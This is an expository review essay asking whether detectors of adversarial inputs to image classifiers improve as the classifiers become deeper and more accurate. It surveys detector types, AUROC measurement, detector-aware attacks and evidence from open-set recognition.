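# Do detection methods for adversarial inputs improve as classifiers become deeper and more accurate?

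## What does a detector read from a classifier, and how is its success measured?

An adversarial input is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen change so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. The best-known example began with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered its pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with high confidence (reviewed in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

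The change is not random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues computed it with one formula, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, the error measure that training minimizes, and its gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the error. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated norm. This attack uses the maximum norm, so no single value may move by more than ε. Other attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the number of pixels it touches. Such a small step can do damage because its effects add up, whereas those of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed.

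Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, reveals little about this weakness. Robust accuracy is the share still labelled correctly under the worst permitted alteration, and the gap between the two can be enormous. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, trained a classifier with a clean accuracy of 89.11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An attack that repeats the gradient step many times, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, left 0.78%. (Any one attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might exist.)

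Instead of hardening a classifier against adversarial inputs, one can leave it unchanged and add a detector, which scores each input and flags it as adversarial when the score passes a threshold. Many detectors compute this score from signals inside the classifier they protect, called the base classifier. The inheritance argument is that when the base classifier improves, its signals improve, and so the detector improves without being changed. How plausible this is depends a good deal on which signal the detector uses.

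### From pixels to probabilities

A deep classifier is a chain of functions. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, write it as

g(x) = f_L( f_{L−1}( … f_1(x) ) )

where each f is a layer and L, the number of successive layers, is the depth. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations. The backbone, which is everything except the final classification step, turns the image into a list of numbers called the feature vector, h(x). The last step computes one logit per class, z_c = w_c · h(x) + b_c, and the softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities:

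p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits of 4, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

A detector can take its signal from any point in the classifier's chain of layers. That point is its reading position, which should not be confused with the network's depth, since a detector on a 100-layer network may well read the tenth layer.

### The kinds of detector

**Output scores.** The cheapest detectors use the class probabilities alone. The maximum softmax probability is the largest p_c, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated a low value as a sign of trouble. As a detector score:

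s(x) = 1 − max_c p_c(x)

Entropy, H = −Σ p_c log p_c, is closely related to the maximum probability. It is near zero when one class holds almost all the probability and largest when the classes share it evenly. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals log C − H for C classes, and its results closely tracked those of the maximum probability.

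Both scores rely on the base classifier being confident about clean inputs and less confident about adversarial ones. An attacker can influence the confidence on adversarial inputs. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) noted that an attack that stops when the wrong class reaches about 50% leaves an input that is often easy to detect. An attack that continues past that point doesn't leave this low confidence. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

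**Density and distance in feature space.** Detectors of this kind ask whether the feature vector lies where clean inputs of the predicted class usually lie. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimated a kernel density. For an input with predicted class t, they summed over the training inputs x_i of that class:

K(x) = Σ_i exp( −‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖² / σ² )

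A training input close to x contributes nearly 1 and a distant one nearly 0, so a low total is suspicious. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. Too small a value gives a spiky estimate full of gaps, and too large a value blurs the classes together. The method uses the last hidden layer because each class was expected to form a simpler region there than among raw pixels. In a small test on digits that followed an attack step by step, the density under the true class fell, the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the moment the label changed. The paper acknowledges that the method can miss an adversarial input that lands very near the wrong class's region, because its density is normal.

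Local intrinsic dimensionality replaces the question of how many neighbours a point has with the question of how fast their number grows with distance. If F(r) is the share of data within distance r of x, the quantity is r·F′(r)/F(r), taken as r shrinks to zero. On a flat sheet the count grows with the square of the distance and the answer is 2. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated it from the distances r_1 to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

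LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σ_i log(r_i / r_k) )⁻¹

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimated dimensionality of about 1.7. Neighbours at 3, 3.4, 3.8 and 4 give about 8, because none is close and all are at similar distances. The idea is that clean inputs lie on surfaces of low dimension, and that an attack, which can change every coordinate, pushes the input off its surface to a spot whose neighbours come from several surfaces. In the paper's illustration, an adversarial point and a clean point have the same kernel density and the same mean distance to their neighbours, but the estimated dimensionality is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the clean one.

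Local intrinsic dimensionality is a less reliable signal than the geometry suggests. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found it ineffective against adversarial inputs generated using a different network. Such inputs often mislead the base classifier too, so this weakness matters in practice.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the centre of a class, in units that take account of how widely features normally vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all of them, then scored

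M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

A very negative M means that x is far from every class. Suppose one feature normally has a variance of 4 and another a variance of 0.25. A deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance along the first and 4 along the second, whereas both would add 1 to the squared Euclidean distance. The formula fits best if every class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. Lee and colleagues argued that a softmax classifier makes this plausible, because a model built on such clouds yields class probabilities of the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also be accurate with features of another shape. They computed the score at many layers and added the results with learned weights. On a residual network, with the threshold set to pass 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the combined score detected 95.8% of the inputs from one strong attack, compared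 with 82.9% for local intrinsic dimensionality.

All of these scores depend on how the backbone arranges its features, and accuracy is only indirect evidence of that arrangement. A classifier needs its classes to lie on the right sides of its boundaries, but a distance detector also needs them to be compact. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) supports this. It attached auxiliary networks to intermediate layers, which produced more tightly clustered features, and two older feature-based detectors improved when they used these features.

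Instead of using a chosen formula, a detector can be a second network that learns to tell adversarial inputs from clean ones by the classifier's activations. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, froze a 32-layer residual network with a clean accuracy of 91.3% and attached a small network to one of its layers. They generated an adversarial counterpart for every training image and trained the small network to output p_adv, the probability that an input is adversarial. The detector flags x when p_adv(x) passes a threshold. Against attacks that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, it correctly classified more than 80% of a test set that was half clean and half adversarial.

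This approach works if the attack leaves a regular trace in the activations and the training attacks resemble the real ones. A detector trained on large perturbations, for example, did poorly on small ones. The approach also ties the detector to its backbone, because another backbone can change both the number and the distribution of the values the detector receives. *GraphRectify* (2026) gives this reason for feature-based detectors in general.

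**Prediction before and after a change to the input.** Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier twice, once on the input and once on a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or with each pixel smoothed against its neighbours. The score is the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities:

s(x) = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

The L1 distance between the classifier's predictions for the original and simplified images ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is completely confident in a different class for each. Simplifying the image tends to destroy a finely tuned perturbation, so the prediction changes sharply.

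This kind of detection requires a stable base classifier, one that gives nearly the same answer when a clean image loses a little detail. Stability varied widely across the datasets that Xu and colleagues tested. To keep false alarms to 5% with the same smoothing filter, they needed a threshold of 0.0029 for handwritten digits, 1.1296 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1472 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For some clean photographs, the classifier's output changed by more than half the maximum possible amount.

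**Consistency between layers.** The last group compares layers with one another. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) follows an input through the blocks of a residual network and records its features at each one as a path. Every class has a typical path as well, made of the class averages. The detector measures how well the two agree by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

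and applies a threshold. A clean input should stay close to the path of its own class throughout, whereas an adversarial one should drift towards the wrong class in the last layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also builds its detector on inconsistency between layers, and so does layer regression, which predicts late features from early ones and scores the error. What the base classifier must supply is an orderly progression of features on clean inputs, so that a break in it stands out.

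Studies disagree about which layer is best for a detector to read. Ma and colleagues saw the gap in dimensionality widen in later layers. Metzen and colleagues got their best results from the middle of the network for most of the attacks they tried. Lee and colleagues found that, for one attack, early features gave better separation than the final ones. These findings can all be right because the detectors and attacks differ. A deeper network therefore gives a detector more layers to read, but the added layers may not be useful.

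### Counting success

The usual measure of a detector's success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of adversarial inputs caught against the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0.

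If a detector gives four clean inputs scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four adversarial inputs scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, there are 16 pairs of one clean and one adversarial input. The adversarial scores 0.4 and 0.5 are each higher than three of the clean scores, and 0.7 and 0.8 are higher than all four. The adversarial input therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 14/16 = 0.875. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly. A threshold of 0.35 catches all four adversarial inputs but also flags one of the four clean inputs, while a threshold of 0.65 flags no clean inputs but misses half the adversarial ones.

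An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks clean inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones more often than not. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so the score still carries information, but the defender has to choose the direction in advance. A detector that flags low confidence will fall below 0.5 against an attack that makes the classifier more confident than it is on clean inputs, and reversing the score would make the detector miss the attacks it used to catch.

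If a detector already reaches an AUROC of 0.998 with a weak classifier, a better classifier can add at most 0.002, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. This ceiling effect can make it hard to tell whether the better classifier has a real advantage.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. (If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99.) In a test with as many adversarial inputs as clean ones, 95% of its alarms are genuine. If it instead screens 100,000 inputs of which 100 are adversarial, it catches 95 of those but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. The AUROC is the same in both settings because it does not depend on how common attacks are. For this reason, Xu and colleagues, who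 expected most real traffic to be harmless, set their threshold by the rate of false alarms, and Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a second measure that depends on the mix of inputs.

Any such figure also depends on which adversarial inputs are counted, since some attempts fail to change the label. Aldahdooh and colleagues define the detection rate over only the attempts that succeed. This is sensible for a single classifier but makes classifiers harder to compare. A more robust classifier lets fewer attempts succeed, and those that do may be harder to detect. Detectors on two classifiers are then tested on different sets of inputs, even if the attack and the budget are the same.

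### What the attacker knows

A static attack aims at the base classifier alone, without regard to the detector. A detector-aware attack comes from someone who knows the detector and tries to mislead it together with the classifier. Metzen and colleagues wrote down a simple version. Where the static attacker raises the classifier's loss J_cls, the detector-aware attacker raises a mixture:

(1 − σ) · J_cls(x, y) + σ · J_det(x, adversarial)

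J_det is the detector's loss when the correct label is "adversarial", so increasing it lowers p_adv. Setting σ = 0 gives the static attack. At σ = 1, the attack aims only to evade the detector, which the attacker can do by leaving the image unchanged. Useful attacks use values of σ between 0 and 1.

Aldahdooh and colleagues describe an attacker with intermediate knowledge of the detector. This attacker knows the detector's type and input features, but has no access to its architecture or training data and must build a substitute.

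A score against static attacks measures whether adversarial inputs look unusual when they were not designed to evade the detector. This is informative about the classifier's signals, but it is weak evidence of security. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten detectors they examined by designing attacks with the detector in mind.

### What "a better classifier" can mean

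The phrase "deeper and more accurate" covers classifiers with more layers, higher clean accuracy, or a newer design. Design changes include the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, and the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes each patch's features using information from the other patches.

In practice, depth and accuracy tend to increase together, because engineers add layers to gain accuracy. Plain networks became hard to train beyond a few dozen layers, and residual connections largely removed that obstacle, which allowed networks to become both deeper and more accurate. Newer designs often come with more training data and longer training as well. Other properties change even within one family. The standard 34-layer residual network ends in a feature vector of 512 numbers and the 50-layer version in one of 2,048, which affects any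 detector that measures distances between feature vectors.

Comparisons across datasets also vary the difficulty of the task. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested detectors on a six-layer network for handwritten digits (98.73% clean accuracy), an eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 (89.11%) and DenseNet201, a network of about 200 layers, for a 200-class set of photographs (65%). The deeper networks are less accurate here because their tasks are harder.

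The same caution applies to a pattern that seems to favour the inheritance argument. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability to tell a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. The AUROC was lower for classifiers with higher test error: 0.97 at 1.69% error, 0.93 at 4.96% and 0.87 at 20.7%. But each figure comes from a different dataset, and the inputs were unaltered. Isolating the effect of accuracy would require keeping the dataset and network fixed and comparing, say, an early stage of training with a late one. Depth is harder to isolate because adding layers to a fixed design usually changes accuracy too.

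## Why might a better classifier give a better detector?

Written out in steps, the inheritance argument has three premises:

1. The detector computes its score from the base classifier's features, or from class probabilities that depend on those features.
2. A better classifier has tighter classes, meaning that inputs of one class get similar features, and the classes lie further apart.
3. An adversarial input has features that fit neither its true class nor the class it imitates, and the misfit is easier to see when the classes are tight and far apart.

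If all three hold, the detector improves whenever the classifier does.

A toy case with a single feature shows how this could work. The clean inputs of two classes follow bell curves centred at 0 and D, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway, at D/2. The detector's score is the distance from the centre of the predicted class. Suppose an attack pushes an input just over the boundary and stops there. Its score is D/2, and only clean inputs in the outer tail of their class score higher. With D = 3, the classifier has a clean accuracy of 93.3% and the detector has an AUROC of 0.933. With D = 6, the figures are 99.9% and 0.999. Accuracy and AUROC are practically equal here, so the argument holds. But the toy case assumes that accuracy comes from separation between the classes and that the attack stops at the boundary, and either assumption may not hold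 for real classifiers and attacks.

A second version of the argument concerns only clean inputs and does not depend on where adversarial inputs end up. A clean image that the classifier gets wrong often has low confidence or features that lie between classes, which many detectors treat as signs of an attack. A more accurate classifier gets fewer clean images wrong, so fewer of them look like attacks, and the defender can set a stricter threshold at the same false alarm rate.

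### Blaming the classifier for weak detection

Researchers often use the argument in reverse and attribute a detector's disappointing results to a mediocre classifier, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) do in *Attack as Defense*. Their detector attacks every incoming input, counts the steps until the label changes, and treats an input as suspicious if that takes very few steps. Training tends to move clean inputs away from the classifier's boundaries. Most attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they leave their inputs just across a boundary, where the label is easy to change again.

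The method worked well on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it had trouble detecting attacks made with the fast gradient sign method. Its best version reached an AUROC of only 0.712, while local intrinsic dimensionality, an older method, scored 0.789 on the same inputs. Zhao and colleagues suggested that the base classifier, a 12-layer network with a clean accuracy of 80.3%, was too poor. They reasoned that clean images were also easy to attack, so clean and adversarial inputs had similar step counts. They proposed using a state-of-the-art classifier or adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial inputs so that it resists them.

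They had tested their detector on a better CIFAR-10 classifier, a GoogLeNet with 90.5% accuracy, and name it as an example of the first remedy. They also used two small digit classifiers with nearly equal accuracy. The table gives the AUROC of the best of their four detector versions for the three attacks that both set-ups share.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 80.3% accurate | CIFAR-10, 90.5% accurate | Digits, 99.1% accurate | Digits, 98.3% accurate |
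|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.712 | 0.900 | 0.992 | 0.988 |
| Saliency-map attack (changes few pixels) | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack (seeks the smallest change) | 0.999 | 0.918 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

The first row supports the remark, with a large gain in detection. In the last row, however, the detector did worse against Carlini and Wagner's attack on the more accurate classifier. Neither row isolates the effect of accuracy, because the network design and the software changed too. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the constant that weighs success against the size of the change also went from 0.02 to 0.6. The digit columns suggest that this constant matters, since detection of that attack fell there as well, although accuracy barely differed. The fast gradient sign method had the same budget for both CIFAR-10 classifiers, so its settings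 are a less likely explanation for the gain in the first row.

The remark fits a fifth network poorly. A 101-layer residual network on ImageNet had an accuracy of 77.36%, lower than that of the classifier they blamed, yet detection AUROCs were between 0.963 and 0.996 for every combination of attack and detector version. Because ImageNet has a thousand classes, 77% is much harder to reach there than 80% is on CIFAR-10. Even so, the raw accuracy figure can hardly explain why the detector worked.

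Zhao and colleagues' explanation is really about margins, the distances between clean inputs and the nearest boundary. They estimated the smallest change that would alter the label of each of 100 images. For clean digits the average was 3.56, about 33 times the figure for digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. For clean CIFAR-10 photographs it was 0.39, only 1.4 times the figure for altered ones. Accuracy measures how many inputs lie on the right side of a boundary, not how far from it they lie. The CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier was fairly accurate on clean images but got almost nothing right under attack. One of their own remedies, adversarial training, widens margins but usually lowers clean accuracy, so if both remedies work, accuracy is probably not the reason.

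The same reasoning appears in work outside image attacks. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) trained a classifier on three types of epileptic seizure at a time and tried to flag recordings of other types. Accuracy on the known types ranged from 55% to 74%, depending on which type was held out. On truly unknown types, the maximum softmax probability gave an AUROC of 0.551, barely above chance, and a score computed from the logits gave 0.642. The paper describes the classifier's performance as moderate and says that this limits any detector that relies on it. That is plausible, but the AUROCs are averaged over all four rounds, so they can't show whether detection was better in the rounds where classification was better. Layer regression, which predicts late features from early ones, also assumes a highly accurate classifier.

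### Unfamiliar classes as an analogy

The best evidence for the argument comes from open-set recognition, a related problem in which a classifier trained on some classes must flag images of classes that were not in its training data. Out-of-distribution detection is the broader task of flagging any input from a different source than the training data. Both tasks often use the same scores as adversarial detection, such as the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance, so the argument's first two premises apply to them unchanged.

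*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes were also better at detecting inputs from unknown ones. One might expect the reverse, because a stronger classifier is fitted more closely to its own classes. The study trained one small network by three methods on standard sets of digits and photographs, each time holding back some classes as unknown, and averaged the results over five ways of dividing the classes. Accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for the unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would put all points on a rising straight line.

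But that figure mixes easy and hard datasets, which may account for part of the correlation. The ImageNet experiment avoids this. It tested classifiers from five design families, all with the same thousand known classes, on a thousand unknown classes that resembled the known ones ("hard") and a thousand that did not ("easy"). The correlation was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among residual networks alone, it was 0.99 for the hard classes and 1.00 for the easy ones.

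The residual networks are the most informative about depth because they differ mainly in their number of layers. But their accuracy also rises with depth, so the experiment can't show which of the two helps the detector. A correlation of 1.00 also doesn't measure the size of the gain, since the line could be steep or nearly flat. The vision transformer departed from the trend, and its earlier training had included some of the "unknown" categories.

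Vaze and colleagues explained their result by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a confidence of p, a share p of its answers is correct:

P(ŷ = y | confidence = p) = p

Here ŷ is the predicted label and y the true one. With unlimited data, minimizing the usual training loss yields a calibrated classifier. A classifier with a lower test error should be closer to calibrated, they argued, so its low confidence should be a more reliable sign that something is wrong. But calibration is a property of averages over inputs like the training data. An image of an unknown class has no correct label among the options, and the formula does not limit how confident the classifier can be about it.

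They also concluded that open-set recognition can improve simply by borrowing advances in ordinary image classification, which is the inheritance argument in its purest form. Their simple baseline set new records on four of six benchmarks after they trained it longer, used more varied training images and other standard techniques, and switched from the largest probability to the largest logit.

#### Where the correlation breaks down

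*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, reported that out-of-distribution detection improved with accuracy on small datasets but worsened as accuracy rose on large ones.

Wang and colleagues also report a cleaner counterexample on a small dataset, CIFAR-10. They trained an 18-layer residual network with and without Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels. Mixup raised accuracy slightly, from 95.45% to 95.81%, but lowered the average AUROC on images from six other datasets from 0.934 to 0.878 for the maximum softmax probability and from 0.944 to 0.866 for the largest logit. In their open-set tests, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability hardly changed (0.889 and 0.891). They suggest that Mixup trains the network to divide its confidence between two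 classes, which shrinks the large values that normally mark a familiar image. Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to give equal probabilities to every class on unrelated images, had the opposite effect. It lowered accuracy to 94.16% and raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability to 0.986.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran the most controlled test of what they call a widely held assumption, that a more accurate classifier brings stronger detection "for free". They compared 56 classifiers that shared the same design, a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, and differed only in how they were trained. They ran 21 detectors on each, against eight sets of out-of-distribution images. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the figure for the original training recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, it declined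 slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08). Over the whole range, the correlation was close to zero (0.04).

Even in the rising part, most of the classifiers had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and also squeezes the logits together. The network trained this way with a budget of zero had 75.90% accuracy and an average AUROC of 0.889, while one of the more strongly trained networks had 56.15% and 0.745. Because the training changed so much besides accuracy, this gap is weak evidence that accuracy itself improves detection.

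The decline in detection among the most accurate classifiers bears on premise 2. Krumpl and colleagues traced it to training techniques such as Mixup and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. These techniques compress the feature space, which makes clean and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Tighter features therefore help a detector only if the inputs it should catch don't also move closer to the clean ones. The decline was marked for detectors tuned to the activations of conventionally trained networks and negligible for some others. The match between detector and classifier explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of either alone.

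A similar pattern appears with more varied designs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, plotted the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability against ImageNet accuracy for 54 classifiers. The relation was nearly linear for weak and middling classifiers. From about 75% accuracy upwards, the points scattered on the harder test set, and the pre-training data mattered more.

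Li and colleagues also explain why accuracy might not be enough. Training teaches a classifier to distinguish its own classes and doesn't require it to learn anything else. They trained an 18-layer residual network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, since the network had never had to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance flagged the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. The first two premises hold well enough here, but the third fails because the dogs don't stand out from the cats in the features the classifier has learned.

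Larger models reduce the problem. To find out how much, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features and treated its remaining error as unavoidable. No real detector would have both kinds of examples. For one of the largest vision transformers, pre-trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's error was still over 5% on their hardest test. Real detectors did considerably worse, because there was no way to tell in advance which of the many features would matter.

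#### How much do fewer mistakes help?

The second form of the argument allows a rough calculation. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well detectors distinguish unfamiliar images from clean ones, separately for clean images that the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. For the maximum softmax probability, the AUROC was 0.907 for the first group and 0.677 for the second. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. If both stay fixed while accuracy rises from 76% to 90%, the overall AUROC rises from 0.852 to 0.884.

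A detector based on the distance to the nearest training features scored 0.891 and 0.840 on the two groups, so the same improvement in accuracy would add less than 0.01. GRAM, which uses statistics of the activations at many layers, scored 0.897 on both and would gain nothing. Fewer mistakes on clean images therefore modestly help the detectors that read only the classifier's output. An attacker who alters only the adversarial inputs can't remove this benefit, but an experiment that discards the clean images the classifier gets wrong will not show it.

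### From unfamiliar inputs to adversarial ones

Nobody chose the pictures of dogs with the classifier in mind. They landed among the cats by accident, whereas an attacker can search for such a place. The search uses the gradient of the loss, which runs backwards through the same layers that the detector reads. To raise the logit of a wrong class t above that of the true class y, the attack has to increase

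z_t − z_y = (w_t − w_y) · h(x) + b_t − b_y

and the only part of this that it can influence is the feature vector h(x). The attack must therefore move the features in the direction that the classifier treats as evidence for the wrong class. For a detector that checks whether features look typical of the predicted class, this may be a move towards looking normal.

Premise 1 still holds, and it helps the attacker, who can change what the detector measures by attacking the classifier. Premise 2 is unaffected because it concerns clean inputs. Premise 3, that an input in the wrong class stands out, becomes weaker. In the toy case, if the attack continues past the boundary until the feature is 1 away from the wrong centre, the AUROC is about 0.7, whether D is 3 or 6. If the attack reaches the centre, the adversarial input's score is zero and every clean input looks more suspicious.

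Wide separation still has some value, because the attacker has to move the feature further. Suppose the perturbation budget lets the attack move the feature by up to 2.5. With D = 3, the attack can cross the boundary at 1.5 and get within 0.5 of the wrong centre. With D = 6, it can't reach the boundary. But a network might achieve the wider separation by amplifying the small differences in the image that distinguish the two classes, and it would then amplify the attacker's changes too. If the attack's reach doubles along with D, it again crosses the boundary easily and ends up 1 away from the wrong centre. Clean accuracy would rise from 93.3% to 99.9% with little or no gain against this attack. Robust accuracy is a better guide because it depends on whether the attacker's reach exceeds the distance to the boundary.

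Attackers can also choose how large a lead the wrong class must have, using the confidence setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack. When Zhao and colleagues raised this setting from 0 to 8 on digits, the number of steps needed to change the label again grew from 1 to about 43, while the Euclidean size of the perturbation grew only from 1.71 to 2.53. The estimated margin for these digits was still far smaller than for clean ones (0.17 against 3.56). For photographs, the gap in the earlier test was much narrower (0.13 for altered images against 0.39 for clean ones).

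In some respects, adversarial inputs may be easier to detect than the analogy with unfamiliar classes suggests. An unfamiliar image can differ from the training data in any way, while an adversarial image must stay within a small distance of a clean one and still contains most of the evidence for its true class. Early layers may keep responding to that evidence after later layers have switched to the wrong class, creating a mismatch that detectors could find by comparing layers. A static attack also isn't designed to move an image's features to the centre of the wrong class. The features may fall short of the centre, or overshoot it and become more extreme than those of any clean input. Detection of static attacks could therefore improve with the classifier, even though the premise fails in general.

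Supporting premise 3 would require evidence of where adversarial inputs land as classifiers improve. A convincing test would use classifiers of one design and one dataset, attack the same images with the same budget, and measure how far the altered features lie from the wrong class in units of that class's spread. It would include attacks that continue well past the decision boundary. If the distance grew with accuracy or depth, the premise would hold for static attacks. A higher AUROC alone would be weaker evidence, because it could come from fewer misclassified clean inputs. Reporting the AUROC separately for correctly classified clean inputs, as Krumpl and colleagues did for unfamiliar images, would show whether it did.

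## How does an attack's effect grow from layer to layer, and does a longer network show it more clearly?

An attack barely changes the pixels, yet it can move the features in the last layers far enough to change the label. The change must therefore grow as it passes through the network. If it grows faster than harmless changes do, each added layer makes it easier to distinguish from them. This is the most direct reason to expect depth to help a detector, and it doesn't require the classes to be tightly clustered or far apart.

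### Growth as a product

The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs. For layer f_k, it is the smallest number L_k such that, for all u and v,

‖f_k(u) − f_k(v)‖ ≤ L_k · ‖u − v‖

Applying this to one layer after another gives a limit for the whole chain. If z_n(x) stands for the activations after n layers and δ for the change to the input, then

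‖z_n(x + δ) − z_n(x)‖ ≤ L_1 · L_2 · … · L_n · ‖δ‖

In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) used this product to argue that adversarial inputs should be easier to recognise in the hidden layers than in the pixels. They wrote that, in practice, each layer's constant is greater than 1 and the whole network's constant is usually close to the product.

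Suppose an attack's effect grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer and that of harmless noise by 1.15. (Both rates are invented.) The difference is small in any one layer, but it compounds:

| Total growth | After 18 layers | After 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 26.6 | 492 |
| Harmless noise | 12.4 | 116 |
| Ratio of the two | 2.2 | 4.3 |

If real networks behaved like this, a detector would find the attack about twice as conspicuous in the longer one.

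But the product is only an upper limit, and it can be far above the actual growth. For example, if one layer stretches horizontal distances by a factor of 3 and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the opposite, each has a Lipschitz constant of 3. The product is 9, but no change grows by a factor of more than 1.5 over the two layers. To get near the limit, a change must point in a direction that every layer stretches strongly. Random noise spreads over all directions, whereas an attack that follows the gradient is aimed at the ones that this particular network stretches, so it is plausible that attacks grow at a higher rate than noise.

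It also suggests that an attack made for one network should grow less in another. *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on an 18-layer residual network with adversarial inputs computed on other networks. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.877 to 0.803 when the inputs came from networks of other designs, and to 0.604 when they came from an adversarially trained network of the same design. The training of the network used to compute the inputs thus mattered more than its design. But the detectors had learned from attacks on the 18-layer network itself, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar test inputs rather than weaker growth.

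### What holds the growth back

If the correction that a residual block adds to its input has a Lipschitz constant of L, the block can stretch distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. A longer network may divide the same work among more blocks, each making a smaller correction. If each of n blocks has L = 2/n, total growth is at most (1 + 2/n)ⁿ. This limit is 6.7 for 18 blocks and 7.0 for 34, and it stays below 7.4 at any depth, so extra layers would add almost nothing to it.

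Batch normalisation divides each feature by its typical spread. This can shrink an attack's effect, but it shrinks the differences between clean inputs by the same factor, so a detector that measures distances in units of normal spread works just as well.

Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, suggested that residual connections and normalisation may make a network more stable by reducing the size of its weights. That was a remark rather than a finding. Their measurements come from two older networks without residual connections, AlexNet with 8 layers and VGG-19 with 19. They computed how much an attack's relative size grows between the input x and the logits y:

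κ = (‖δ_y‖ / ‖y‖) / (‖δ_x‖ / ‖x‖)

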